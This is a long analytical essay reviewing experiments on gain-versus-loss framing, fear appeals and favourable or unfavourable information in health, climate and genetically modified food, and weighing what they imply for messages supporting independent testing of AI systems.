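Everyone read the same four recommendations, adapted from World Health Organization advice: stay at home unless absolutely necessary, avoid all but necessary shops, cover the nose and mouth in public, and isolate completely after exposure to the virus. Each person also saw one of six messages at the top of the page, chosen at random. Three described gains and three described losses, so that the result would not depend on a single phrase. One gain message opened with "There is so much to gain" and said that by following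 the steps "you can protect yourself and others". The matching loss message opened with "There is so much to lose" and warned that otherwise "you can endanger yourself and others". A second pair used "You have" in place of "There is" and mentioned the consequence before the steps. The third pair referred directly to staying healthy or getting sick.

People then said how likely they were to follow the four steps in the coming week. They rated five policy statements, such as that health officials should do everything in their power to stop the spread even if it severely limits daily life. Finally, they rated how anxious, afraid and fearful they felt, and chose whether to receive more information.

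| Outcome | Average with loss wording, compared with gain wording |
|---|---|
| Intention to follow the steps (1 to 7) | 0.03 higher |
| Support for government powers to stop the virus (1 to 7) | 0.04 higher |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (1 to 7) | 0.01 higher |
| Share of people who wanted more information | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | 0.28 higher |

Only the difference in anxiety was statistically significant in the main analysis. Among these health studies, the policy question is the closest match to the AI testing rule, because it concerns whether the government should restrict people for safety. Support for government powers was d = 0.03 higher with loss wording, and the data are hard to reconcile with an effect above 0.06, or about 2 percentage points. With about 8,000 people in each group, the experiment probably didn't miss a useful effect.

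The result for intentions is weaker evidence because the average answer was already 6.47 out of 7, so no message could have raised it much. There was more room to increase support for government powers, which averaged 5.67, and requests for more information, which a quarter of people turned down. Loss wording didn't increase either one. If anything, it may have put a few people off learning more. When Dorison and colleagues reran the analysis in other reasonable ways, most versions showed a drop in requests for information, always of less than 4 points.

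The anxiety result was much firmer, with an effect of d = 0.25 that appeared in all 162 versions of the analysis. The gap in anxiety between the wordings was nearly one and a half times the gap between people who had and hadn't been exposed to COVID-19, though the authors acknowledge that being exposed and coming through unharmed may have made some people calmer. Even with loss wording, average anxiety was only 2.58 out of 5. People who were already worried about their health reacted no differently from everyone else.

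The paper describes loss wording as increasing anxiety, but every participant read a message, so gain wording could have calmed people instead. The experiment measured responses only once, right after reading. Although 27% of participants couldn't correctly identify the message they had seen, the results were similar among those who could.

Wording can matter more when people choose between policies that carry different risks. Hameleers and Boukes, in *The Effect of Gain-versus-Loss Framing of Economic and Health Prospects*, showed Dutch citizens scenarios that described possible responses to the pandemic in terms of lives or the economy. As in the disease problem, but now in a real crisis, people leaned towards the safer policies when the scenarios described gains, while support for the riskier ones grew when they described losses, and the effect was stronger for health than for the economy.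 A message that only urges people to support AI testing resembles the 84-country study, while a debate over whether to accept a safe delay or gamble on faster cures is closer to the Dutch one.

### Vaccine messages since the pandemic

Most trials compare gain and loss wording only with each other, so they don't show whether either works better than no message. In *Communication-based interventions to increase COVID-19 vaccine willingness and uptake*, Iannizzi, Andreas and colleagues (2025) looked for trials that compared each wording with no message.

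Iannizzi and colleagues conclude that gain wording may have little or no effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for both gain and loss wording. In three studies with 4,336 people, gain wording raised intention by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, or about 11 percentage points if half would have agreed anyway. But two of those studies found an increase and the third found none, and under the review's own rule, results this inconsistent should not have been averaged. Loss wording had no average effect in four studies with 2,521 people.

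The results for loss wording were mixed too. At least one trial found that it raised intentions compared with no message, while two others, with 976 people in total, found that it lowered intentions. The decreases could be backlash, or they could be the chance variation that appears when many small studies measure an effect close to zero.

None of the studies of gain or loss wording in this review measured whether people got the vaccine. This matters because other kinds of message did better on behaviour than on intentions. Information about the vaccine barely changed stated intentions in studies that used a rating scale, but it raised vaccination from about 14% to 17% in studies that measured uptake. Messages that appealed to social norms and moral values showed the same pattern, and raised uptake by 28% in relative terms. These were mostly different studies with different messages, so they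 can't show that intentions are useless as a guide, but they do suggest some caution about dismissing a message because it failed to change what people said they would do.

The review appeared in May 2025, but its search for studies ended in July 2022. A newer review by Neil-Sztramko, Clark and colleagues (2026), *What effect do public health messaging strategies have on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, hasn't changed the conclusions much. They looked at trusted messengers and cultural tailoring as well as wording, in groups such as older people, Indigenous peoples and healthcare staff, and found that some strategies may slightly raise the intention to vaccinate in some groups. Because the evidence was so limited, they suggested that health agencies might need other approaches, such as working with communities to build trust.

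### Which results apply to AI

These trials are a good guide for a campaigner who has decided to talk about cures and is choosing between "tests help us keep the cures" and "without tests we may never get the cures". Judging by the trials, either sentence should win about the same support. The second might make readers more anxious, though possibly less so than in the COVID-19 experiment, where the loss was participants' own health during a pandemic.

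The trials provide much less evidence on whether a message should be about cures or deaths. *Why it is good to communicate the bad* sorts messages into four types, by whether they describe following or not following the advice and whether they mention a gain or a loss. The four types for the testing rule are shown below.

| | AI's benefits | AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| With tests | Obtain a gain: we get the cures. | Avoid a loss: millions of people stay alive. |
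| Without tests | Forgo a gain: we never get the cures. | Suffer a loss: millions of people may die. |

A trial of gain against loss wording compares the top row with the bottom row, but the lost-benefits warning and the harm warning are both in the bottom row. Some health trials also cross columns by comparing good health with disease, but these are two sides of the same consequence, since someone who stays free of skin cancer has healthy skin. In the AI case, a cure for Alzheimer's and a system that kills millions are separate events.

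For that reason, the small averages don't rule out a large difference between the two warnings. Nearly everyone has heard that smoking causes cancer, so rewording that fact gives a smoker no new information. A lost-benefits warning may tell people something they had not considered. The results from the Indian mothers and the vaccine information campaigns suggest that giving people useful information can have a much larger effect than rewording it.

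Supporting a testing rule also differs from looking after one's health. A person who flosses controls the decision and gets most of the benefit, whereas a voter who favours AI tests can't bring them about alone and may doubt that they would work. Dentists have had decades to show that brushing prevents decay, but nobody can yet point to an AI catastrophe that a testing rule prevented. Such doubts might make any message about AI less effective than a health message, or they might make people's views on AI easier to change than habits they have had since childhood. We can't tell which from the health trials.

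## Randomised experiments on climate messages

Climate policy resembles the AI testing rule more closely than vaccination does. A carbon tax, like a testing rule, achieves little unless a government applies it to everyone, and both impose costs now to prevent harm that would mostly come later. Climate researchers therefore often measure support for laws, the outcome that a campaigner for AI testing wants to change.

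Climate campaigners face a similar choice. They can warn about floods and heatwaves, or they can talk about co-benefits, the good things that climate policy brings besides limiting climate change, such as cleaner air and new jobs. Switching to co-benefits seems to change support for policy very little. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because climate policy itself produces the cleaner air and the jobs, whereas the cures would come from AI, which a testing rule might slow.

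### Four reasons to cut emissions

*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with nearly 1,700 Americans. Each person read a short text that gave a reason for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. One text gave the usual reason, that cuts would reduce the risks of climate change. The others stressed innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. People then answered questions about their support for climate policy, plans to change their own behaviour, and willingness to get involved as citizens.

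None of the alternative reasons did reliably better than the usual one on any of these measures. They also didn't persuade sceptics, the people such messages are supposed to reach. Among people in the first experiment who did not think climate change was serious, some of the largest estimates were negative, though chance could explain them. Bernauer and McGrath had copied parts of their wording from a 2012 study by Bain and colleagues, who reported that co-benefits could motivate climate change deniers, but Bernauer and McGrath could not reproduce that result.

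Bernauer and McGrath argue that one more paragraph makes little difference because people in these experiments have already heard years of claims and counterclaims about the climate. Ideology and income also shape people's views, and no message can change those. They advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification for climate policy, since public attention is limited and emphasising co-benefits may draw it away from the risk.

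The experiments had at most about 420 people per message, so they could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points. But they do rule out the large gains some advocates of co-benefits had hoped for.

### A preference for opportunity

Four years later, a larger experiment seemed to show the opposite. *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support* (Dasandi, Graham and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the UK and the US in October 2020. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately.

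Each participant saw five pairs of climate messages and chose the message in each pair that would make them more likely to support climate policies. Each message described either climate change as the greatest threat or tackling it as the greatest opportunity. It then gave an example related to health, the environment, the economy or migration, and said who would be affected (the reader, their community, their country or the world) and when (now, by 2030 or by 2050). This gave 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 possible messages.

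This design measures effects with the marginal mean, which is how often people chose a message with a given feature. A feature that makes no difference scores 50%. For example, suppose opportunity messages had a hypothetical score of 53%. Half of their appearances would have been against other opportunity messages, where the average must be 50%, so they would have won 56% of their contests against threat messages. Dasandi and colleagues plot the marginal means on a chart, but in the text they report only which features made a significant difference.

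Messages that presented climate change as an opportunity worked better than those that presented it as a threat in China, the UK and the US. The framing made no significant difference in India, and in Germany the threat messages worked better. Dasandi and colleagues suggest that German politicians and media have stressed the threat for so long that talk of opportunity may seem to undermine that message. The effects of a message's subject were more consistent across countries. Environmental examples helped in all five countries and health examples in four, while economic examples had no significant effect in any country and migration examples had a negative effect in all five.

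The preference for opportunity was stronger among people who weren't concerned about climate change. They made up a quarter of the American sample and less than 17% of the other samples. Among concerned people in the UK and the US, the choice between threat and opportunity made no significant difference.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bernauer and McGrath found no effect in the US but Dasandi and colleagues did, so nationality can't explain the disagreement. Differences in the messages may explain some of it. Both studies found that economic benefits gave no advantage, and their results differ mainly on health. Dasandi and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic may have made health more prominent in people's minds.

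The most important difference between the two studies is probably the outcome they measured. Dasandi and colleagues asked people which message would persuade them, and people may be poor judges of that. Even someone who opposed every climate policy had to pick one message from each pair, and there was no control group that read no message. A message could therefore be chosen every time without changing anyone's mind about policy. The results hardly changed when the researchers excluded people who would pay nothing for climate policies, but this shows only that firm opponents weren't responsible for the pattern. Bernauer and McGrath gave each person one justification and then asked about support, which is much closer to what a campaigner needs to know.

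People may prefer hearing about opportunities without becoming noticeably more supportive. If a focus group likes a message about AI and cures better than one about AI and deaths, the campaigner has learned very little about whether that message would increase support for the testing rule.

The wider literature looks more favourable to framing than it should. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, collected 121 experiments and found that 92% reported a significant main effect. They then surveyed the experimenters. Of the 63 who replied, 50 had also found effects that were not significant, but only 24 of those 50 had published them, usually alongside significant ones. Bernauer and McGrath, who now publishes as Beiser-McGrath, both co-wrote this review, so they had a stake in the answer. Still, a success rate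 of 92% is hard to believe for a technique whose effects are usually small.

For the review, Fesenfeld and colleagues also reanalysed ten American studies that had reported different effects on Democrats and Republicans. In nine of them, the party differences were no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis accounted for other traits, such as age, that might also affect how people respond. Such traits, rather than a lack of concern, could also explain the stronger preference for opportunity among unconcerned people.

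### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, invited researchers around the world to propose interventions and tested 11 of them in a single experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some people only read a short text, while others wrote letters or described how climate change would affect them. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

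Afterwards, people rated four statements about the danger of climate change and nine policies, such as higher taxes on fossil fuels. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task of searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

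| Outcome | Overall average | Most effective intervention | Effect compared with the control group (94% credible region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | 85.7 | Making climate change feel close, with local disasters and a writing task | 2.3 points higher (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | 72.2 | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult | 2.6 points higher (2.0 to 3.2) |
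| Willingness to share the fact | 56.9% | Reading a frightening account of climate change | 12.1 percentage points higher (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Pages of the tree task (0 to 8) | 5.2 | None | No gain from any intervention |

A 94% credible region is a range that has a 94% chance of containing the true effect, given the data and the statistical model. The first two effects are movements along a scale and the third is a share of people, so the frightening account wasn't necessarily five times as powerful as the letter.

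That account is the nearest climate equivalent of a stark harm warning. Participants read that people who worry about melting glaciers and rising seas have barely begun to imagine the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. The account made participants more willing to share the fact, including many who doubted climate change. But it also led them to plant fewer trees, and it lowered support for climate policy among those whose belief in climate change started below about 65 out of 100.

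Both failures are less clear than they look. Vlasceanu and colleagues didn't measure belief before the account but estimated it from people's later answers, so the result for doubters is less secure than the averages. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people may have had less patience left for searching through numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the frightening account was not among them, and fatalism may also have played a part.

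The results for sharing suggest that how widely an AI warning spreads may be a poor measure of its effect. A frightening post about AI could reach millions of people and still lower support for the testing rule among readers who were unsure about the danger.

The letter is harder to interpret. People imagined a child under five who would read it in about 2055, and described what they had done and wanted to do to leave that child a healthy planet. Of the 11 interventions, it is the closest to the lost-benefits warning, because it draws attention to a good future that present choices could secure. It also raised support for policy across nearly the whole range of climate beliefs. But people wrote about their own efforts, which may have made them want to live up to what they had written. No group wrote to the same child about disaster instead, so we can't tell whether the hopeful future caused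 the effect. Campaigners would also struggle to get voters to write a hundred-word letter to a child before hearing about AI testing.

### Newer experiments

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. They measured what people would do for climate policy as well as for the climate itself, including signing petitions, donating, and writing letters that the researchers delivered to elected representatives. One intervention described co-benefits such as economic growth and cleaner air, and asked people to write about any they had experienced. Another presented climate change as a threat to health. Neither was the most effective at promoting public, political or financial advocacy, the three kinds the study measured. The letter to a child, included again for comparison, had no significant effect on public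 advocacy after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Telling people about successful campaigns and how good it feels to take part had the most consistent effect. It raised public advocacy, such as joining a march or signing up for a newsletter, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up experiments suggested it worked mainly by convincing people that collective action succeeds. An AI campaigner might therefore gain more from showing that safety rules can pass and work than from choosing between messages about cures and messages about deaths.

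Two other successful interventions focused on the loss of things Americans already have. One described pollution as tainting the country's sacred natural places. It raised financial advocacy by 6 points, with a similar effect among Republicans. The other presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life. It raised the odds of writing to a representative by 27%, which would take the share of people who wrote from 41% in the control group to about 47%. Both results fit loss aversion, but the texts also appealed to purity or patriotism, so the sense of loss may not have caused the effects.

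In another recent experiment, the way energy policies were introduced made little difference to average support but had opposite effects on different groups. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked 12,325 people in six European countries about the same three energy policies. Some first read about floods, droughts and food prices, and others about energy shortages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Average support was 4.76 out of 7 with the climate introduction and 4.79 with the energy one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the climate introduction raised support among people who said the climate crisis had most changed how they saw their future, and lowered it among those who named immigration or the economy.

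Both introductions described harm, so the experiment doesn't compare threats with opportunities. But it suggests that a warning about lost cures might win over people who care most about medicine and lose the support of some who care most about jobs.

Matching a message to its audience can also reduce support. In a second experiment, with 4,520 Swedes, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Political framing for climate policy support*, introduced climate policies in the language of Sweden's political parties. An introduction about a fossil-free welfare state and a just transition lowered support among left-leaning voters compared with a neutral introduction. One about economic growth and innovation, which resembles the optimistic case for AI, had little effect on support among right-leaning voters.

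In recent tests backed by campaigners, messages about direct harm did better than optimistic ones. In June 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a study of more than 83,000 adults in six countries, which it had helped to fund. The study recommends talking about pollution, health and household costs. CleanTechnica's *Fixing climate communications* (2026) reported that messages about financial harm or health did better than those about jobs and innovation by nearly 2 to 1. According to Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action*, a survey of about 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa found that information about health risks was twice as likely to raise support for climate policy as economic or environmental messages. These ratios don't show how large the effects were, since a gain of 2 points is also twice a gain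 of 1. The findings agree with Dasandi and colleagues that health is a better subject than the economy, although the newer tests presented health as a warning.

### Where the benefits come from

A message about co-benefits gives people another reason to support climate policy. Someone who thinks global warming is exaggerated may still want cleaner air, which could explain why unconcerned people in the UK and the US preferred to hear about opportunities. A message about cures AI could bring offers no such extra reason, and to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, it may sound more like the argument that slowing AI would delay its benefits.

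None of these experiments tested the climate equivalent of praising AI, which would be to remind people how much they gain from cheap petrol and flights, then ask them to support a carbon tax so that climate collapse doesn't take those things away. Opponents of climate policy are more likely to talk about what people would have to give up, and that can work. In DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026), researchers reported that presenting climate policy mainly as a threat to social justice lowered support for government action.

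The preference for opportunity that Dasandi and colleagues found shouldn't apply to the lost-benefits warning, and it may not apply to the gain-worded message about cures. It applies better to the benefits of testing itself. For example, tests might also catch ordinary faults, so that hospitals could rely on the AI systems they buy. People could want that even if they dismissed talk of catastrophe. Judging by Bernauer and McGrath's results, though, this argument probably wouldn't raise support much.

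The modest size of the effects is more likely to carry over to messages about AI. The most successful intervention in 63 countries moved support for policy by less than 3 points out of 100, and it took each participant several minutes of effort. One or two sentences about cures will probably have a smaller effect. The results on health also suggest that a lost-benefits warning should mention diseases before economic growth, but they give at least as much support to a harm warning that describes people getting hurt.

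Messages about AI could still have larger effects than messages about climate. Bernauer and McGrath thought framing might work on people who know little about a subject or hold weak views on it, and far fewer people have a settled opinion on independent AI tests than on carbon taxes. If framing does work on such people, opponents of testing would also find them easier to persuade.

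## Experiments on genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food is a closer match for AI than climate policy is, because the promised benefit and the feared harm come from the same technology. Scientists can alter a crop's genes to make it more nutritious, and critics fear that the alteration will damage people's health or the environment. The two debates also have similar sides. People who talk about the benefits lost by not growing GM crops usually want fewer restrictions, so they are making the delay-cost argument.

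### The dispute over Golden Rice

The best-known example is Golden Rice. Scientists added two genes to ordinary rice so that the grain produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) report in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of going blind. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and hoped for commercial varieties by 2002. Greenpeace and other opponents argued that there were cheaper ways to prevent the deficiency, and that the industry was using the rice to gain acceptance for other GM crops.

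Supporters of golden rice responded by citing deaths from vitamin A deficiency. Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* (2014) estimated that about eight million children died from the deficiency during 12 years of delay, and asked whether opponents of GM food were partly responsible. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* also blamed the opponents.

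Opponents of Golden Rice have had some success in the Philippines. The government permitted commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the state institute behind the local variety. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reported that the court cited the constitutional right to health and the protection of the environment. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The case was still pending in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

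### Counting the life-years lost to delay

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the harm that the delay of Golden Rice had done in India. They measured it in disability-adjusted life-years, which count years lost to early death plus years of poor health, weighted by severity. Using earlier research by Stein and colleagues, they put India's annual loss from vitamin A deficiency at about 2.3 million of these life-years. Under pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them.

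They then added up the savings over all future years, with a discount rate of 3% so that a life-year saved later counts for less. Introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million life-years. Waiting ten years multiplies that total by e^(−0.2955), or about 0.744, which leaves 4.14 million. The delay therefore cost the difference:

5.57 million − 4.14 million ≈ 1.4 million life-years

Without discounting, the loss is about 2 million.

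This method is more careful than counting everyone who died of the deficiency. In the pessimistic scenario, the rice would remove only about 9% of the harm in India, so most of the eight million children would probably have died anyway. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day overstates the harm from AI testing for the same reason.

Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have seen in the rice to justify waiting. They assumed finding out whether the worries were correct would take ten years on average, with a 50% chance that they were not. On those assumptions, waiting makes sense only if the perceived cost is at least 61% of the rice's net value of $2.76 billion, or about $1.7 billion. They treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's economic power. But they calculate it from the delay itself, so if something else held the rice back,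 they would be attributing that effect to the opposition too.

The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little support for the claim that activists had stalled Golden Rice, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (2016). They attributed the delay to the rice's poor performance in test plots in the Philippines.

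Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready by 2002, and that regulation was one reason it wasn't. The rules required approval for each insertion of genes. Testing many versions at once would have been very expensive, so breeders worked on them one at a time. That may well have slowed them down, but it doesn't show that the rice would have been ready in 2002 under lighter rules. Anyone who says that a certain number of people will die because AI testing delays a system must similarly assume that the untested system would have been ready and would have worked.

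### Bidding for yellow rice

Several experiments have measured how favourable and unfavourable information changes what people will pay for GM food. In *Comparing Open-Ended Choice Experiments and Experimental Auctions*, Corrigan, Depositario and colleagues tested this on Golden Rice with 160 students at a Philippine university in 2006. Some students read nothing about genetic modification, while others read favourable information, unfavourable information or both. The favourable text gave the Golden Rice board's view and the unfavourable text gave Greenpeace's.

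One hundred of the students took part in an auction for 500-gram bags of rice. The four highest bidders each bought a bag at the price of the fifth-highest bid. Because students' own bids didn't set the price they paid, they had a reason to bid what the rice was worth to them. The other 60 students saw a list of prices from 5 to 25 pesos and wrote down how many bags they would buy at each, with ordinary rice also available for 15 pesos. Nobody could sell real Golden Rice at the time, so the researchers dyed ordinary rice yellow and later refunded the buyers.

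| Information | Median top price, price list (pesos) | Median bid, auction (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 25.5 |
| Favourable | 25 | 30 |
| Unfavourable | 15 | 18 |
| Both | 17 | 12.5 |

With the price list, unfavourable information had the larger effect. After adjusting for differences between the students and for the 25-peso limit, Corrigan and colleagues found that favourable information raised the price students would pay by about 2 pesos, unfavourable information lowered it by 6, and the two together lowered it by 5. In the auction, favourable information had no significant effect. Oddly, students who read both sides bid less than those who read only the unfavourable one. The researchers suspect that the auction groups were too small or needed more practice. Each auction group had only 25 students and each price-list group only 15, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

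Other experiments show a similar pattern. Corrigan and colleagues describe auctions in which Tegene and colleagues (2003) sold three foods with and without a GM label. People who read only unfavourable information bid 35% to 38% less for the labelled food, while those who read only favourable information bid at most 4% less. Those who read both bid 16% to 29% less. If both kinds of information had carried equal weight, the discount would have been around 20%, so the unfavourable information probably carried more weight for some of the foods, but not clearly for all three.

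Fox, Hayes and Shogren (2002) had already found the same imbalance when they auctioned pork treated with radiation to kill germs. Participants read favourable or unfavourable descriptions of irradiation, and the unfavourable ones had more influence on how much people would pay. The imbalance therefore isn't limited to GM food and may apply to any unfamiliar treatment of food.

### Does it help to speak first?

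If bad news counts for more, supporters of a technology might try to reach people before critics do. Lee, Popp and colleagues (2018), in *Information and order of information effects on consumers' acceptance and valuation*, tested whether the order matters with 117 people in Arkansas, who bid three times for packets of edamame, or young soybeans. Everyone first bid without any information. One group then read favourable information about GM soybeans before its second bid and unfavourable information before its third. The other group read the unfavourable information first.

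In the group that got the good news first, the average bid for a GM packet went from $1.00 to $0.98, then dropped to $0.78 after the bad news. In the group that got the bad news first, it dropped from $1.08 to $0.82, then recovered only to $0.85 after the good news. The total fall was about 22 cents in either order.

None of these changes was significant in Lee and colleagues' simplest tests, but those tests appear to treat each round's bids as coming from different people. Their regressions, which account for the same person bidding three times, showed a significant drop after the unfavourable text and no gain from the favourable one.

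Lee and colleagues attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good. A simpler explanation may be that the favourable text offered little to someone choosing a snack. It said that GM soybeans were cheaper to produce, gave farmers more flexibility and had a smaller carbon footprint. Shoppers can also easily avoid the risk by buying ordinary soybeans. Patients who hope that AI will cure their disease have no such substitute, so they may give the good news more weight than these shoppers did.

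If the imbalance carries over to AI, the harm warning should sway people more than the delay-cost argument, because the harm warning is the bad news about the technology. The lost-benefits warning is harder to place because it praises AI and then describes a disaster. That is a little like giving people both good and bad news, and the results for labelled food suggest that this puts them off the technology less than bad news alone. The comparison is loose, though, because none of these experiments told people that a disaster would take the benefits away, which is the point of the lost-benefits warning.

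### When favourable information works

Some experiments have found that favourable information about GM food makes people more willing to eat or buy it. Lusk and colleagues (2004) measured how much people in the US, England and France would have to be paid to eat GM food. Information about benefits to health, the environment or society significantly lowered the amount in four of the five places studied, according to Corrigan and colleagues. Lee and colleagues cite an Irish auction in which favourable information significantly raised what people would pay for GM potatoes.

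People's prior knowledge may affect how they respond. In an experiment by Huffman and colleagues (2007), which Corrigan and colleagues also describe, people who knew little about genetic modification marked down GM food most heavily after reading only unfavourable information. Those who read both sides marked it down less, by about as much as those who read only the favourable side. Most voters know little about independent AI tests, so a campaigner's warning about harm may not outweigh an opponent's talk of cures.

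Lee and colleagues report that Rousu and colleagues (2007) found that verifiable third-party information weakened the effect of the unfavourable information. That result may help the case for the testing rule, since independent tests would provide such information. A company with a safe product could gain from those tests.

In Jayson Lusk's 2003 survey of households in Mississippi, people who had heard a script meant to stop them exaggerating said they would pay an average of $0.87 a pound for Golden Rice, compared with a reference price of $0.75 for white rice, as Corrigan and colleagues report. About 62% said they would pay at least 10 cents more. This suggests that people value extra vitamins, but nobody had to pay. The 12-cent difference is a comparison with the price of ordinary rice, so it doesn't show how much a message about the benefits changed anyone's mind, although the survey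 is sometimes cited as evidence that such information makes people willing to pay extra for GM food.

The style of a message can matter as well as its content. Yang and Hobbs, in *Information Framing Effects in Biotechnology Communication*, surveyed 804 Canadian adults about sliced apples that would not turn brown or contained more antioxidants. Some read a scientific text about the benefits, while others read a story about a mother of two whose family tried a new apple. The story reduced opposition more than the scientific text did.

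*Effects of Multipart Media Framing on Consumer Attitudes Toward Biotechnology* (Özgen Genç and Tarı Kasnakoğlu, 2015) describes an experiment in Turkey on people with a negative view of biotechnology. They received a favourable message from a doctor, set either in a television show or in a science magazine. People whose dislike was mostly intuitive became more positive. Those with analytical or ideological objections did so only after the magazine version. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient and had no control group, so some of the change may have come from asking people twice. They also cite a 2003 study by Scholderer and Frewer in which favourable information could make people more negative.

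### Buying the product and testing it

Nearly all of these experiments measure acceptance of a technology, not support for precaution. Someone who pays extra for Golden Rice may still want regulators to test it first, and may even care more about the tests than someone who would never eat it. Favourable information can raise acceptance without changing support for testing.

*Framing of GMOs in American media and its effects on attitudes* reports an experiment with 182 people in three groups. News that stressed risks or opportunities changed people's intentions and their attitudes to GM food, but it had no significant effect on what they did. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on behaviour. Still, a campaigner who saw only the attitudes would have expected a larger effect on behaviour than the experiment found.

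Tallapragada, Hardy and colleagues came closest to asking about policy in *Impact of abstract versus concrete conceptualization of genetic modification (GM) technology*. They had about 1,470 US adults consider either genetic modification in general or ten specific uses of it, including a GM rice. Some assessed the risks, some the benefits, and some both. Everyone then said how likely they were to approve the immediate release of each product.

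People who considered specific uses of genetic modification felt more positive about it, even when the questions were about risks. Those who felt more positive were also more willing to approve release. The researchers chose uses that an earlier group had associated with health or environmental benefits, so a less appealing list might not have had this effect. They also measured feelings and support in the same survey, which makes it hard to know whether the feelings caused the support.

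This result complicates the case for naming a particular cure in a lost-benefits warning. The research on forgotten benefits gave a reason to name one, but doing so may also make people more eager to see the technology released, as the affect heuristic would predict. A warning about losing a cure for Alzheimer's could leave some readers wanting the AI system released now, without the tests.

None of these experiments tested the delay-cost argument itself. The favourable texts described what GM crops could do, but didn't say that people were dying because regulators had held the crops back. The history of Golden Rice doesn't settle how well the argument works either. Its supporters have made the argument for years without getting the rice into Philippine fields permanently, but a court, rather than a vote, halted the growing there. A recent study at Mapúa University in Manila found that communication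 and expected availability in shops were associated with Filipinos' acceptance of the rice, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). Like the earlier findings, this one concerns consumers, and it shows only an association.

An experiment that could guide a campaign for AI testing would give some people the lost-benefits warning and others the argument that delay does harm. It would then ask everyone separately whether they want the AI system and whether they want it tested first.

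## Experiments on backlash, fatalism and opposing messages

In experiments, frightening messages persuade people slightly on average and rarely backfire, although campaigners who prefer to talk about lost cures often worry that talk of death makes people disengage or turn hostile. Some frightening messages have failed with particular audiences, and any warning about AI can become less persuasive once opponents reply to it.

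### How fear leads to action or denial

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why such messages work in some experiments and fail in others.

In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Anyone who thinks it is trivial or remote ignores the message. Anyone who takes it seriously becomes afraid and then judges whether the recommended response would help. This second judgement, of perceived efficacy, combines the belief that the response works (response efficacy) with the belief that one can carry it out (self-efficacy).

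Frightened people who are confident about the response try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who see no useful response try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject or decide that the threat is exaggerated. They may also show reactance, which is resistance to a message that seems to pressure them.

The message "AI smarter than any human could kill everyone on Earth" describes a harm that could hardly be worse, but many readers will think it unlikely and lose interest. The message includes nothing about how to prevent the harm, so the model predicts that readers who believe it will look for reasons to dismiss it or stop thinking about it. Some may become fatalistic.

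The message could also propose a policy: "Congress could require independent tests and block any system that fails, much as regulators already do with new medicines. Call your senator this week." The first sentence is meant to raise response efficacy and the second self-efficacy. But the caller also has to believe that enough other people will call, that Congress will act, and that the tests will catch a dangerous system. People who warn of extinction often add that nobody knows how to control such a system, which makes it harder to believe that the tests will catch one.

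The lost-benefits warning should frighten a healthy reader less. Under the model, this makes the warning less likely to provoke a defensive reaction, but it also gives that reader less reason to act.

### Does fear backfire on average?

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled the available experiments and found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Some people accepted the message and others avoided or resisted it, as the model describes. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they also recommended a convincing response. Messages stating that the recommended action works had an advantage of about d = 0.28 on attitudes, 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour.

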